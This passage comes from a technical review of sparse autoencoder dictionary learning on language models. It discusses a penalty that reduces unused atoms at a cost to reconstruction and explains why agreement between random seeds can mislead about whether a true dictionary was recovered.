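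Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared length of the code and lowers the l1 penalty for atoms that are often active. If a dictionary contains the same atom twice, the l1 norm is the same however we divide a positive coefficient between the two copies, but the squared length is smallest when we divide it equally. The squared penalty therefore makes the code unique here, but less sparse, because it uses both copies.

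The remedy greatly reduced the number of unused atoms but made reconstruction worse.

| Model and average number of active atoms | Unused atoms, TopK | Unused atoms, new method | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32 | 88% | 55% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 128 | 80% | 39% | 66% | 47% |

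Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs without the extra loss that practitioners normally use to revive unused atoms, so the comparison overstates their method's advantage over standard practice. Their main experiments also don't compare atoms between seeds. The method makes the ideal code less sensitive to the signal, but nobody has shown that it makes separate runs learn similar atoms.

### Agreement on a wrong dictionary

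Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering a true dictionary, but it doesn't prove that the runs have recovered one (see the first section). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment suggests one reason. The correlations between features determine how the atoms tilt and are the same for every seed, so independent runs could learn nearly the same mixed atoms.

Using the same random seed can also inflate agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They suspect this helped another group match atoms across neighbouring layers.

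Two runs can agree poorly even when both recover the true atoms well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 atoms on data from 80 true ones. The best 80 learned atoms matched the true dictionary at an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the surplus atoms varied from run to run. With 80 learned atoms and 800 true ones, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the shares of unused and duplicate atoms along with stability across seeds, which would help tell these cases apart.
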